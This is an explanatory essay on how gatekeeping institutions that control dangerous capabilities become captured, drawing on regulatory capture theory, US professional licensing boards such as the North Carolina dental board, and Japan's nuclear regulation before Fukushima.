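# Gatekeeper Capture: How Institutions That Control Access to Dangerous Capabilities Come to Serve Themselves

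## What gatekeepers are and how they come to serve themselves

A gatekeeper is a person or institution whose permission others need before they can obtain or use something. One of the most common reasons societies set up gatekeepers is to control access to dangerous capabilities, which are knowledge, materials and technologies that have legitimate uses but can do serious harm in the wrong hands. Examples include a reactor design, an addictive painkiller, a military secret, strong encryption and an advanced AI model. A complete ban would prevent the legitimate uses and open access would allow harmful ones, so somebody has to decide case by case. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides who may run a power reactor, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which new medicines may go on sale, and AI companies decide which customers may use their strongest models.

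Gatekeepers make two kinds of error. A false approval lets through something the gatekeeper should have stopped, and a false refusal stops something it should have let through. Nobody who judges under uncertainty can avoid both, and honest mistakes can be of either kind. Capture differs from honest error because it consistently bends decisions away from the gatekeeper's public purpose and towards a narrower interest.

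### From the railroads to a general theory

Modern writing on capture grew largely out of the study of one agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission. Congress created it in 1887 because farmers and merchants were angry about the rates that railroads charged them. By the middle of the twentieth century the railroads were the Commission's strongest supporters, and Samuel Huntington, a young political scientist at Harvard, tried to explain how that had happened.

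*The Marasmus of the ICC* (Huntington, 1952) argues that an agency can keep its money, legal powers and protection from being absorbed by rivals only while its political supporters outweigh its opponents ("marasmus" means wasting away). Until the First World War, the Interstate Commerce Commission was supported by farmers, shippers and presidents such as Theodore Roosevelt. Then the worst abuses ended and shippers lost interest, farmers lost influence as people moved to the cities, and the White House became less interested in strict regulation. The Commission turned for support to the railroads, the one group that still cared a great deal about what it did.

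The Commission's alliance with the railroads hurt the railroads' competitors. Barge operators who complained in the mid-1930s about their rates relative to rail waited until July 1948 for a decision. In 1950 the bureau that dealt with water carriers had 21 employees, about one per cent of the Commission's staff. Huntington thought the alliance was also ruining the Commission, since truck, barge and air transport were growing while the railroads declined. He wanted Congress to abolish the Commission as an independent body and divide its work among three commissions inside the Department of Commerce.

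Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) generalised this kind of story into a life cycle, in which a commission passes through gestation, youth, maturity and old age and loses vigour on the way. The life cycle describes the railroad case well enough, but it explains less than Huntington did, because age alone does not explain why a commission would drift towards the industry rather than towards some other group.

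In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and runs mainly for the industry's benefit from the start, rather than drifting that way over time. Firms want to use the state's power to coerce, which they lack themselves. They prefer this to a cash subsidy because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then take a share. Stigler's example was the quota system that limited oil imports. It cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the refiners if they could have kept newcomers from claiming a share. He therefore proposed the general hypothesis that every industry with enough political power will try to control entry.

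In Stigler's account, voters put up with this because each loses only a little from any one policy, and learning about it would take more effort than defeating it would be worth to them. The firms stand to gain a lot and know what they want. ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, traces this part of the argument to the economist Mancur Olson, who had argued that compact groups organise more easily than large, scattered ones.

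Stigler claimed more than his evidence showed. His best-known test used the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were tighter where railroads made mostly short hauls, where trucks threatened them most, and looser where many farmers owned trucks. But limits were also looser where roads were better, and Stigler had included road quality to represent the public's worry about damaged highways. For the smaller class of truck, the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation among states. By his own figures, then, a public interest mattered as well as private ones. An essay in ProMarket for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness, with the "as a rule" sentence as the main example.

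Stigler never used the words "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, but the label stuck to it anyway. The legal scholar Richard Posner was already using the label a few years later in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, though he called it "a poor term" that would do for now.

The term "capture" served for forty years, but people used it so loosely that two Harvard scholars, Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, tried to define it precisely. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) says capture occurs when regulation, as written or applied, repeatedly serves the regulated industry instead of the public, and does so through "the intent and action of the industry itself". The last condition is the most demanding, because an industry that merely benefits from a rule doesn't meet it.

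### Interests other than an industry's

Carpenter and Moss call "regulated industry" a convenient shorthand and acknowledge that a labour union or an activist group could also capture a regulator. The shorthand is too narrow for gatekeepers of dangerous things, and the definition of capture should include three other interests.

A gatekeeper has interests of its own: its budget, powers, reputation and freedom from blame. Huntington's account already depends on this self-interest, since the railroads gained influence because the Commission wanted to survive. An agency with the same wish may act differently in other circumstances. If legislators and newspapers punish it for every accident and never for a delay, its safest course is to refuse access. No industry asked for that outcome, so a definition of capture that covers only industry influence would exclude it.

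Political capture occurs when officeholders use a gate to reward friends, punish opponents or serve their own ends. Stigler wrote that a party with a monopoly of government could be expected to keep most of the benefits of regulation, and he relied on competition between parties to prevent this. In a 2002 study of the rules for starting a business in many countries, Simeon Djankov and his co-authors concluded that strict rules appeared mainly to benefit politicians and bureaucrats. Carpenter and Moss fairly object that the study used national aggregates and allowed for only two kinds of regulation, good and captured.

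Political influence differs from political capture, since voters elect governments partly to change how agencies behave. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied mine safety in the United States and found that political appointees changed enforcement beyond anything the industry did. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the Carpenter and Moss volume, Wallach stresses how different that is from mine owners dictating terms. A president has captured a gatekeeper if he has it grant access to donors and deny it to critics, but not if he makes it stricter or laxer for everyone.

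Finally, in self-dealing, a gatekeeper that also makes, uses or sells what it controls favours its own interests. The classic theory offers little help here because a railroad commission doesn't own the trains it regulates. But a spy agency that advises on other people's encryption while trying to read their messages has a stake in its own advice, and a company that sells an AI model has a stake in how it rations access, even if no outsider lobbies them.

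### How a biased gatekeeper decides

To see how these interests affect decisions, suppose that approving an application brings the public a benefit of 10 if the thing proves safe and a harm of 90 if it does not. If p is the chance of harm, the expected benefit is 10 × (1 − p) and the expected harm is 90 × p. The two are equal when p is 10/(10 + 90), or 10%, so the public should want approval only when the chance of harm is below 10%.

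An official who gets credit for only a fifth of the benefits but takes the blame for all of the harm weighs 2 against 90, so the highest chance of harm the official will accept falls to 2/92, or about 2.2%. This official turns down an application with a 5% chance of harm, which is a false refusal because approval would leave the public better off by 5 on average (9.5 in expected benefit less 4.5 in expected harm).

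Another official feels all of the benefit, perhaps because the applicants are future employers, but only a fifth of the harm, which falls on strangers. That official weighs a benefit of 10 against a harm of 18, so the highest chance of harm they will accept rises to 10/28, or about 36%. They would therefore approve an application with a 30% chance of harm, a false approval that leaves the public worse off by 20 on average.

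Where an official draws the line depends on the ratio between the two shares. An official who feels a fifth of the benefit and a fifth of the harm will draw it at 10%, exactly where the public would, so feeling only part of the consequences does not move the line. Unequal shares do move it, and they arise easily because the victims of a false approval are identifiable people with families, while most of the people a refused medicine would have saved never learn that it existed.

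Which bias does more damage depends on who applies. If applications are spread evenly across all levels of risk, the lenient official does about eleven times as much damage as the timid one. If nearly all of them carry a 5% risk, the lenient official does no damage, while the timid one blocks almost everything worth approving.

An error in this sense is a decision that was wrong given what the gatekeeper could know. A sound decision to approve something with a 5% chance of harm is still sound if the harm occurs. Kwak (2014) makes the same point about bank regulation before 2008 in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*. He doubts that the crash was a fluke, but he concedes that, because outcomes depend partly on luck, the crash alone cannot prove that the policy was bad.

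### Entry-barrier, corrosive and cultural capture

Stigler had in mind an industry that wants more regulation, as long as the burden falls on others. In entry-barrier capture, the rules become stricter for newcomers to protect incumbents. In the example, the gatekeeper draws the line at 36% for incumbents and at 2.2% for everyone else. This can look like admirable caution to outsiders, because the public record fills up with refusals. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let a single new long-distance carrier start since its creation in 1938.

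Barriers can also arise without capture. Proving that a drug is safe and effective costs a great deal, and a large company can bear that cost more easily than a small one. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that even rules which improve health or safety on balance can hold back competition in this way. The advantage to big firms may be a side effect of a rule the public would want anyway.

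In corrosive capture, by contrast, firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Kwak gives a clear example from the financial crisis. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, let the lender IndyMac backdate an injection of capital, so that it looked sounder than it was and escaped further restrictions from another regulator. Leniency served the Office's own interests as well as the industry's, because the Office was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, and those firms could choose a different supervisor. It seems to have courted them by promising lenient supervision.

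Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of their book, judge that corrosive capture is now probably much more common than the entry-barrier kind, because so much modern regulation covers health, safety and the environment across all industries, and firms would mostly like less of it. Posner, writing in the same volume, concluded that the word "capture" was no longer useful. His conclusion fits gatekeepers less well than it may fit regulation in general, because deciding who may enter is their whole job, and an incumbent who wants to keep rivals out still knows whom to lobby.

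Cultural capture is one way either result can come about. Kwak argues that officials can come to see the world as the industry does without a bribe or even a job offer, and he names three channels: people trust those they see as members of their own group, defer to those of higher status, and lean towards those they know socially. Laboratory work supports each general tendency. In one experiment, participants offered more money to people whom the experimenters had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz, although the labels were in effect random. Kwak also describes a visit that staff of the new consumer finance bureau paid to a large financial institution in 2010. An employee of the bank's regulator was in the room, and said "No, I'm one of you" when an executive took them for a visitor from the bureau.

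A culturally captured official may still set the maximum acceptable risk at 10%, as the public would wish, but sincerely estimate the risk at 5% when an observer less friendly to the industry would say 20%. The official then approves with a clear conscience, which makes cultural capture hard to detect. Kwak (2016) fully concedes this difficulty in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, because regulatory decisions always have several sufficient causes and nobody keeps data on whose children go to school together. Carpenter and Moss still apply the same test to cultural capture as to other kinds. They count a change in the intellectual climate as capture only if firms deliberately brought it about for their own benefit and it harmed the public.

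### Weak and strong capture

Stigler's followers tended to treat capture as a reason to abolish the regulation. Carpenter and Moss argue that the right response depends on how much of the regulation's public benefit survives. They call capture weak when it reduces a rule's benefit but still leaves the public better off than it would be with no rule, and strong when the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it entirely.

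Moss and Carpenter subtract a rule's costs and the loss due to capture from its benefit. Capture is strong if the remainder is below the level that justifies having the rule, and weak otherwise. For example, if the benefit is 100, the costs are 40 and the required net benefit is 0, capture is weak when it causes a loss of up to 60 and strong when the loss is larger. A loss of 70 would leave a net benefit of −10.

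The strength of the capture therefore depends on more than the size of the bias. A rule with a benefit of 1,000 and costs of 40 could lose half its value to an industry and still be well worth keeping. A marginal rule, with a benefit of 100 and costs of 95, becomes worse than no rule if it loses 6. For dangerous capabilities, the benefit of having some gate may be very large, so even a badly biased gatekeeper can be better than none. Where strong capture is corrosive, meaning that the industry has weakened the rule, removing the rule would only complete that weakening. Moss and Carpenter recommend replacing the regulator in that case, as France did with its medicines agency after a drug scandal.

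They suspect that strong capture is rare. Their cases are mostly American agencies subject to court review, press scrutiny and public comment rules, so this is less certain to hold for gatekeepers that work in secret or answer to nobody outside.

### What it takes to prove capture

Accusations of capture are easy to make, and a wider definition makes them easier. Carpenter and Moss ask an accuser to state what the public interest is, specifically enough that someone could show the account to be wrong. The accuser must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the special interest, and give evidence that the special interest acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

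The public interest is the hardest to settle. Carpenter suggested in a later essay for ProMarket that the statute can serve as the measure, since an elected legislature passed it and the courts can interpret it. That helps where there is a clear statute, but often there isn't one. In the 1990s the American regulator of national banks declared that late fees on credit cards counted as "interest", which freed Citibank from California's limits on such fees while a customer was suing the bank over them. That looks bad, but Kwak admits one can argue that sparing banks fifty different sets of fee rules lowers the cost of credit for everyone.

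Most accusations of capture fail to show that industry influence caused the outcome. Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon afterwards became attorney general, advised a railroad president in 1892 not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the Commission would become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it records what one interested man expected to happen and cannot show that it did. They apply the same standard to the economist Kip Viscusi, who noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply, and inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. That may be true, but rules also persist through inertia, because American lawmaking has many veto points, or because the public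 likes them.

Hardly any case meets this high standard. Carpenter and Moss say the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest, but that even there the proof is elusive. Other famous capture stories have fared worse under scrutiny. Wallach argues that, after defining the concept narrowly, several contributors to the book use it loosely, and that a charge of capture lets people impugn an opponent's motives while appearing to do social science. He thinks cultural capture is especially open to this abuse, because anyone who finds the industry's case persuasive comes under suspicion.

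Wallach is right about the temptation, and the remedy is to grade the evidence. A stated public interest and a clear shift away from it, without proof of cause, support only a suspicion of capture. When the interest served is not an industry's, there may be no lobbyist's letter to find, so proof of cause has to take another form. If a gatekeeper is protecting itself from blame, its refusals should rise after a scandal even when the risks it assesses have not changed. If it is self-dealing, it should treat its own products more leniently than a rival's equally dangerous ones. A politically captured gatekeeper should treat friends more leniently than critics. All of these comparisons require the files on failed applications, which gatekeepers seldom publish.

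## Professional licensing boards in the United States

A licensing board is a state body that decides who may work in a particular profession. In *Foxes at the Henhouse* (2017), the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth counted 1,790 of these boards in the United States, including those for doctors, nurses, engineers, auctioneers and shorthand reporters. Industry capture should be easier on these boards than almost anywhere else, because state law usually puts members of the profession in charge and they don't have to lobby for the position.

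The share of American workers who need a licence depends on the definition. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger put it at 29% in 2008. Allensworth counts only licences that require a significant investment in education and exams. A Cato Institute review of her 2025 book gives her estimate as almost 20% of workers, or nearly thirty million people, in about three hundred professions.

### How a board works

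A state legislature creates a board by passing a "practice act", which defines the profession's work, sets the basic entry requirements, and leaves most other decisions to the board. The economist Alex Tabarrok notes in Marginal Revolution's *The Licensing Racket* (2025) that there is no separate government bureau for hair braiding, for example.

The governor usually appoints a licensing board's members, often after consulting the state's professional association. Most members hold the licence that the board issues. They keep their full-time jobs and receive travel expenses or a small daily payment. The few lay members typically know neither the profession nor regulation, and *Doctors Playing Lawyers* (Allensworth and Gallagher, 2024) judges their influence to be weak.

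To get a license, an applicant normally has to graduate from an accredited school and pass an exam. The board writes the detailed rules and decides individual applications.

Members of the profession judge complaints against licence holders at several stages. One member first says whether the complaint describes improper practice. If it does, investigators collect files and interview witnesses, and then another professional, or a panel with a professional majority, decides whether to bring charges. A lawyer for the board sends the accused either a private warning or a formal charge. Many charges end in a settlement. The rest go to a hearing before board members, who can issue a reprimand, impose probation with conditions, or suspend or revoke the licence. Only about 2% of complaints against doctors lead to public discipline, according to a Georgia state audit that Allensworth and Gallagher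 cite, and private discipline is eight times as common.

### The North Carolina dentists

Dentists in North Carolina started whitening teeth in the 1990s. By about 2003, salons, spas and mall kiosks were offering similar peroxide treatments at much lower prices, and dentists began to complain to the State Board of Dental Examiners.

Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board had to be practising dentists, elected by the state's dentists. Hygienists elected the seventh member, and the governor appointed the eighth, a "consumer". No public official could remove an elected member. Eight of the ten people who served on the board in the relevant years had earned fees from whitening teeth, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Examiners v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2015).

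A dentist ran the board's investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part. Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters telling 29 whitening businesses and manufacturers to stop "all activity constituting the practice of dentistry", and some mentioned criminal penalties. In 2007, on its president's instructions, it began sending the letters in response to complaints without investigating them. It also wrote to eleven mall operators and persuaded the state's cosmetology board to warn beauticians against whitening teeth, and the kiosks and salons stopped offering the service.

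The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, brought a case against the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners in 2010. Rosch, in *In the Matter of the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*, wrote for a unanimous Commission that almost all the complaints about teeth whitening by non-dentists came from dentists, and that they often mentioned low prices but rarely mentioned possible harm to customers. The Commission rejected the board's safety argument because there was ample evidence that whitening by non-dentists was safe.

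The board had a legal argument, because North Carolina's statute counts removing "stains" from teeth as dentistry, although it doesn't mention whitening. But the statute gave the board no power to order non-dentists to stop. It could have sued them or referred them to a prosecutor, and a judge would then have decided what the statute meant. It could also have made a formal rule, which would have needed approval from a commission appointed by the legislature. By sending letters instead, the board avoided review by either a judge or the commission.

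This accusation of capture is unusually well documented. Under the statute, the board's purpose is public health, safety and welfare, but the complaints were mostly about price, and the board's chief operations officer said the board was "going forth to do battle" with the non-dentists. The letters had the effect the board wanted.

### Active state supervision

The case reached the Supreme Court on the narrower question of whether the dental board was immune from antitrust law. That law forbids competitors to join forces to shut out rivals, but the Court had held in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) that it does not apply to states acting as sovereigns. A later case extended this immunity to private bodies on two conditions. The state must have clearly stated a policy of limiting competition, and it must actively supervise how the body carries out that policy. The dental board said that it was a state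 agency and so did not have to meet the second condition.

The Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a board must have active supervision if a "controlling number" of its decision-makers are active participants in the market it regulates. In his view, calling the board an agency made no difference, because the danger came from its members' private interests. He worried that professionals can confuse their own interests with the state's goals, but he did not accuse the members of bad faith.

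Kennedy left the form of supervision open but listed some minimum requirements. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, and must have the power to veto or change it, though an unused power is not enough. The supervisor also must not be an active participant in the same market. North Carolina could cite no supervision of any kind, and Kennedy thought that its officials might not even have known that the board had declared teeth whitening to be dentistry.

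Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas, thought the case was simple because the legislature had created the board and given it its powers, which made it a state agency protected by *Parker*. States had put practitioners on medical and dental boards since before the first federal antitrust law of 1890. He wrote that staffing a dental board with accountants would reduce the bias but would sacrifice sensible regulation. The raisin scheme in *Parker* had also given growers decisive power, and the Court had upheld it without asking whether the growers had captured it.

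Alito also found the new test vague. He asked whether a "controlling number" meant a majority or could be a determined minority, and whether a dentist who stopped practising for a single term was still "active". His deeper objection was that capture happens in many ways, so a test based only on who sits on a board is crude.

The test is crude, and it would miss a board of lay members who had come to think like dentists. But courts can apply it without proof of what anyone intended.

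### How many boards look like this one

Allensworth read the statutes behind all 1,790 boards to find out how common the North Carolina arrangement was. For 1,515 of them, or 85%, the law requires a majority of members to hold a licence that the board issues. Some boards license several occupations, such as dentists and hygienists. The law requires a majority from a single occupation on 1,239 boards, or 69%.

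Minutes from more than eighty boards suggest that the professions have more control than the statutes give them, because lay seats stay empty and lay members miss meetings. Connecticut left a lay seat on its board of shorthand reporters vacant for five years. New Jersey's court reporting board is supposed to have six members, without a professional majority, but at several meetings only two members attended, both court reporters, and they made the decisions. It is unclear how typical these boards are, because many boards publish incomplete minutes or none.

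These counts measure the opportunity for capture. A board full of engineers may still judge honestly, so evidence of bias has to come from its decisions.

### Strict with outsiders, lenient with members

In *The Licensing Racket*, Allensworth draws on nearly two hundred interviews and many visits to board meetings to argue that boards are hard on people who want to enter a profession or compete with it, but lenient toward dangerous practitioners already in it.

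The evidence about outsiders in *The Licensing Racket* consists mainly of individual cases. One is a hair braider in Tennessee who ran up thousands of dollars in fines and endured frequent raids, according to Publishers Weekly's review. Several lawsuits involve similar cases. The Texas medical board required doctors to meet patients in person before treating them remotely, which kept a telemedicine company from offering cheap care in remote areas. In Nevada, a firm that ships veterinary medicines directly to customers sued the pharmacy board over an interpretation of the rules that would have put it out of business. Nobody has counted how often boards refuse or pursue outsiders who pose little risk.

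There is more evidence on leniency towards members of the profession, and one case shows how it can come about. In 2014 Michael LaPaglia, a Tennessee doctor, pleaded no contest to state charges of dealing prescription drugs and marijuana from his home. The state's medical board put him on probation and made him give up prescribing controlled substances. While on probation he sold prescriptions for $300 in cash, using a pad with his partner's name on it. Some sheets already carried the partner's signature, and LaPaglia forged it when those ran out. He pleaded guilty to two federal felonies, and in July 2019 he asked the board to let him practise again.

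Two of the three people on the panel were practising doctors. The member who led the discussion was on his second day on the board. He had received a two-hour orientation but no copy of the rules he was supposed to apply. "I saw someone who has a good heart," he said of LaPaglia. Nobody told the panel about a public 2013 ruling in which a federal appeals court condemned a forced body search that LaPaglia had performed on a suspect for the police. The panel gave him his licence back with fewer restrictions than he had been under when he committed the federal crimes.

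Allensworth and Gallagher then coded five years of decisions by the same board, from 2016 to 2020. In 79 cases the board found that a doctor had improperly prescribed controlled drugs, and in 52 of those it let the doctor keep practising, with a reprimand or on probation. More than 10,000 people in Tennessee died of overdoses in those years. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a separate study of more than a hundred cases of opioid overprescribing, in which only six doctors lost their licences.

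Boards are also lenient with repeat offenders. A doctor who has paid out on ten malpractice claims has only about a one-in-three chance of facing board discipline, according to national figures that Allensworth and Gallagher cite. Another national study found that doctors who had returned to work after moderate or severe sanctions were over twenty times more likely to be disciplined again than doctors with a clean record were to be disciplined at all.

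Allensworth and Gallagher compared Tennessee with the United Kingdom to judge whether the state was unusually lenient. In the United Kingdom, tribunals separate from the body that sets medical standards hear these cases. A lawyer normally chairs the tribunal, which follows detailed public guidance on sanctions. The researchers counted as severe any outcome that stopped a doctor from practising, even temporarily.

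| | Tennessee | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Severe outcomes, all coded cases | 149 of 264 (56%) | 192 of 218 (88%) |
| Severe outcomes, sexual misconduct | 67% | 95% |
| Doctors per severe penalty, 2018 | 535 | 1,300 |
| Severe penalties as a share of complaints, 2018 | 1.3% | 2.3% |

The third row is evidence against leniency, because Tennessee stopped a larger share of its doctors from practising than the UK did. Allensworth and Gallagher reply that American doctors probably misbehave more, since they have more to gain from selling prescriptions or unnecessary operations. Tennessee did receive about four times as many complaints per doctor, but nobody knows the true rate of misconduct in either place. British officials can also resolve some milder cases with a warning instead of a tribunal, so the cases that tribunals hear may be more serious. The comparison supports the charge of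 leniency but probably exaggerates the gap.

Capture explains only part of the leniency. Unpaid, untrained people with no guidelines would make poor decisions even if they had no sympathy for the accused, and bringing a doctor to a hearing costs money that boards often lack. No one has shown that doctors set out to weaken discipline in Tennessee, and the "good heart" remark sounds more like cultural capture.

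Poor training and small budgets can't explain why boards treat outsiders more harshly than their own members. North Carolina's dental board found the time and money to pursue non-dentists for whitening teeth, a cosmetic treatment that hardly anyone had called dangerous. A board that was only short of resources would have started with its most dangerous cases.

### Wages, quality and the midwives

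If licensing mainly protected incumbents, licensed workers would earn more and their customers would get little in return. Kleiner and Krueger found that licensed workers in the United States earned about 18% more than similar unlicensed workers, though some of that gap may reflect skills their survey didn't measure.

In 2006 Kleiner used an estimated wage premium to put the cost of licensing to consumers at $116 billion to $139 billion a year. The figure measures money that moves from customers to practitioners through higher prices, although critics of licensing often quote it as pure waste. The loss to society as a whole is a different quantity and depends partly on whether licensing improves the service.

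The findings on quality are weaker. Archbridge Institute's *Book Review* of *The Licensing Racket* calls the research mixed at best, citing a 2022 collection of international case studies that Kleiner edited with Maria Koumenta, and adds that quality is hard to measure.

The best evidence in favour of licensing comes from early twentieth-century midwifery, where the stakes were high and deaths were easy to count. American states and cities introduced laws on midwives at different times between 1900 and 1940. The economist D. Mark Anderson and his co-authors compared places before and after they began to require a licence, and estimated that the requirement reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Childbirth killed many more women then than it does now, and an untrained midwife could easily spread infection, so a basic standard could do a lot of good.

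The midwife study is consistent with Allensworth, who accepts that licensing makes sense for dangerous work that needs professional judgement. The study shows that requiring a licence can save lives, but not that members of the profession should decide who gets one, or that each further year of required schooling brings a similar benefit.

### Weak capture in medicine, strong capture at the edges

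Whether capture is weak or strong depends on the profession. In medicine it looks weak, because even a lenient board keeps out people who never went to medical school, and the alternatives are poor. Hospitals, for example, have often asked dangerous doctors to leave quietly without reporting them. Three hospitals in Dallas did this with Christopher Duntsch, a surgeon who maimed or killed dozens of spinal patients in about fourteen months.

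The loss is still large, and it falls unevenly. In *The Fallen Professional* (2026), an extract from her book published in The Practice, Allensworth explains that mainstream employers avoid doctors with a disciplinary record, so those doctors often end up treating people who are poor, in prison or addicted. Allensworth and Gallagher suspect that overly strict entry rules do even more harm than the bad doctors who stay in practice, because they make care scarcer and more expensive for everyone. If they are right, the best response is to loosen the entry rules and tighten discipline, and a state can do both without abolishing licensing.

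Capture was strong in the case of teeth whitening. The ban, as the board applied it, raised prices and had almost no safety benefit, so the public was better off without it. Hair braiding looks similar. Dentistry as a whole is closer to medicine, so the same board can run a worthwhile licence while also enforcing a restriction that should be scrapped.

### What changed after 2015

The Supreme Court's decision took away state boards' immunity from antitrust suits unless the state supervised them, but it did not order any state to reorganise its boards. A plaintiff suing an unsupervised board still had to prove that the board had unreasonably restrained trade. By 2017 Allensworth had found suits against thirteen boards.

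States could respond by supervising their boards or by changing who sat on them, and some chose supervision. Georgia gave its governor power over board rules in 2016, and a year later Mississippi set up a review commission of the governor, the attorney general and the secretary of state. Texas stopped requiring a first meeting in person for telemedicine in 2017. In 2019 Arizona began to recognise most licences from other states for people who moved there, and many states have since passed similar laws. These laws make it easier for a nurse or an electrician to move, but they don't change who sits on the boards.

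Ten years after the ruling, the Pacific Legal Foundation, a law firm that litigates against licensing restrictions, reported that dental boards across the country had largely ignored it. Decisions in Dentistry's *State Dental Boards Appear to Ignore Supreme Court's Antitrust Ruling* (2025) reports the foundation's finding that active practitioners still hold most of the seats. Such a majority is not illegal in itself, but without proper state supervision it leaves a board as exposed to antitrust liability as North Carolina's was. The Archbridge Institute's review calls reform so far "slow and minor".

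Active supervision addresses only half of Allensworth's complaint, the exclusion of competitors. Competitors who are shut out can sue under antitrust law, but a panel that returns a licence to a dangerous doctor hasn't restrained anyone's trade. Fixing discipline would need a separate reform, and few states have tried one. New York has a separate board to discipline doctors, but doctors are also the majority on its panels.

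## Japan's nuclear regulator before and after Fukushima

Unlike American licensing boards, which are run by members of the professions they license, Japan's nuclear regulator was run by civil servants. A parliamentary inquiry still concluded that the power companies had captured it.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three reactors melted down. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes. Japan's parliament, the Diet, set up the National Diet of Japan Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), its first investigation independent of both the government and the industry. The commission's report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書* (2012), called the accident a man-made disaster and traced it to a reversal of roles between the regulators and the firms they regulated.

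### A regulator inside the promoting ministry

From 2001, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) licensed and inspected Japan's reactors. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power through another arm, the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy. The ministry therefore had a dual mandate to promote nuclear power and to restrain it. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office wrote safety guidelines and reviewed NISA's licensing work but could not give orders to utilities.

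NISA's officials typically changed posts within the ministry every two or three years. An official who drafted a costly safety rule might soon work in the office that had to persuade a town to accept a reactor. Rotation also gave officials little time to gain the expertise to challenge a utility's engineers.

Japanese ministries have also long placed retiring senior officials in industry jobs, a practice called *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven". In 2011 the economy ministry counted 68 former officials who had taken posts at power companies over the previous fifty years. Toru Ishida became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011, a few months after stepping down as head of the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy. But Ishida came from the side of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the count covers the whole ministry. Both are therefore better evidence of the ministry's closeness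 to the industry than of what a reactor inspector hoped to gain by being lenient.

### The whistleblower and the public meetings

In July 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector who had worked at Fukushima Daiichi for General Electric, wrote to the ministry that TEPCO had concealed damage to a reactor's steam dryer. Officials gave his name to TEPCO and left much of the inquiry to the company. In August 2002 NISA announced 29 suspected cases of falsified or hidden inspection results. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by the following spring the company had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks. The regulator eventually exposed the fraud, but its treatment of Sugaoka gave engineers who knew of it a good reason to keep quiet.

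NISA also helped fill public meetings with supporters of nuclear power. In the mid-2000s the government wanted utilities to burn fuel containing recycled plutonium, and it held meetings near the plants to win local consent. Chubu Electric, which owns the Hamaoka plant, disclosed in July 2011 that NISA had asked it to bring people to one such meeting in 2007 and to have residents ask favourable questions. Chubu encouraged its employees and others to attend but declined to plant the questions. Shikoku Electric described a similar request from 2006, and an outside committee appointed by the ministry confirmed that NISA had been involved.

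The meetings are weak evidence of industry capture, because the agency was pressing the companies to help with a government programme. They are much better evidence that the agency's dual mandate had interfered with regulation.

### What the Diet's commission found

NAIIC worked for about six months, interviewed 1,167 people and made more than 2,000 document requests. Its case rests mainly on the regulators' failure to make TEPCO prepare for a larger tsunami, make it strengthen old reactors, and require plants to survive a long loss of power.

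The tsunami warnings began in July 2002, when the government's earthquake research headquarters forecast that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. TEPCO's engineers applied the forecast in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi, where the ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 metres above sea level. The company asked civil engineers to study the matter further. It reported the figure to NISA, the nuclear regulator, on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

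NAIIC found that by 2006 NISA and TEPCO both knew that a tsunami above ground level would cut all power to the plant. They also knew that a smaller wave could disable the seawater pumps and damage the core if it exceeded the roughly 6 metres predicted by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' standard method. In 2009 TEPCO told NISA that a repeat of the tsunami of 869 might reach about 9 metres, but NISA gave no clear order to act. It reviewed tsunami assumptions in private and kept no records. It had also adopted the engineers' method without examining it, although the power industry had been deeply involved in writing it.

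The oldest reactors at Fukushima Daiichi were designed for a peak ground acceleration of only 265 gal, about a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. After new earthquake guidelines came out in 2006, NISA asked every utility to recheck its plants, and TEPCO raised the figure to 600 gal. The company promised a final report by June 2009 but privately postponed it to January 2016. It knew from its own interim calculations that many parts needed strengthening, yet it had done none of the work on reactors 1 to 3 when the earthquake struck. NISA treated the recheck as voluntary and allowed the delay.

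The decision to keep long power cuts out of the safety guidelines predated NISA. In 1991 the Nuclear Safety Commission set up a working group on the loss of all alternating current, which drives a plant's main cooling pumps. Employees of TEPCO and another utility, Kansai Electric, took part. In October 1992 the Commission's secretariat told the utilities to explain in writing why the guidelines need not cover a loss lasting 30 minutes or more. The group concluded in 1993 that no change was necessary, and the exclusion stayed in place until the accident.

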